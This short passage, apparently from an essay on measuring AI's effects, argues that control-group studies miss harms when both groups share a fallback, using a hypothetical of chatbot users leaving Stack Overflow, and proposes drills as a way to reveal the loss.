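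Control groups are least useful when people share the fallback. Suppose a regulator had asked half of the programmers on Stack Overflow to avoid chatbots and let the other half use them. As the chatbot users left, questions from both halves would have gone unanswered. The regulator would have found both groups' fallbacks equally poor and might have concluded that chatbots did no harm. To detect such a loss, it would have to compare whole communities with and without the AI system, and there are rarely enough similar communities to give a precise answer. A drill would at least reveal the loss, since a programmer could post a new question and see whether anyone replied.
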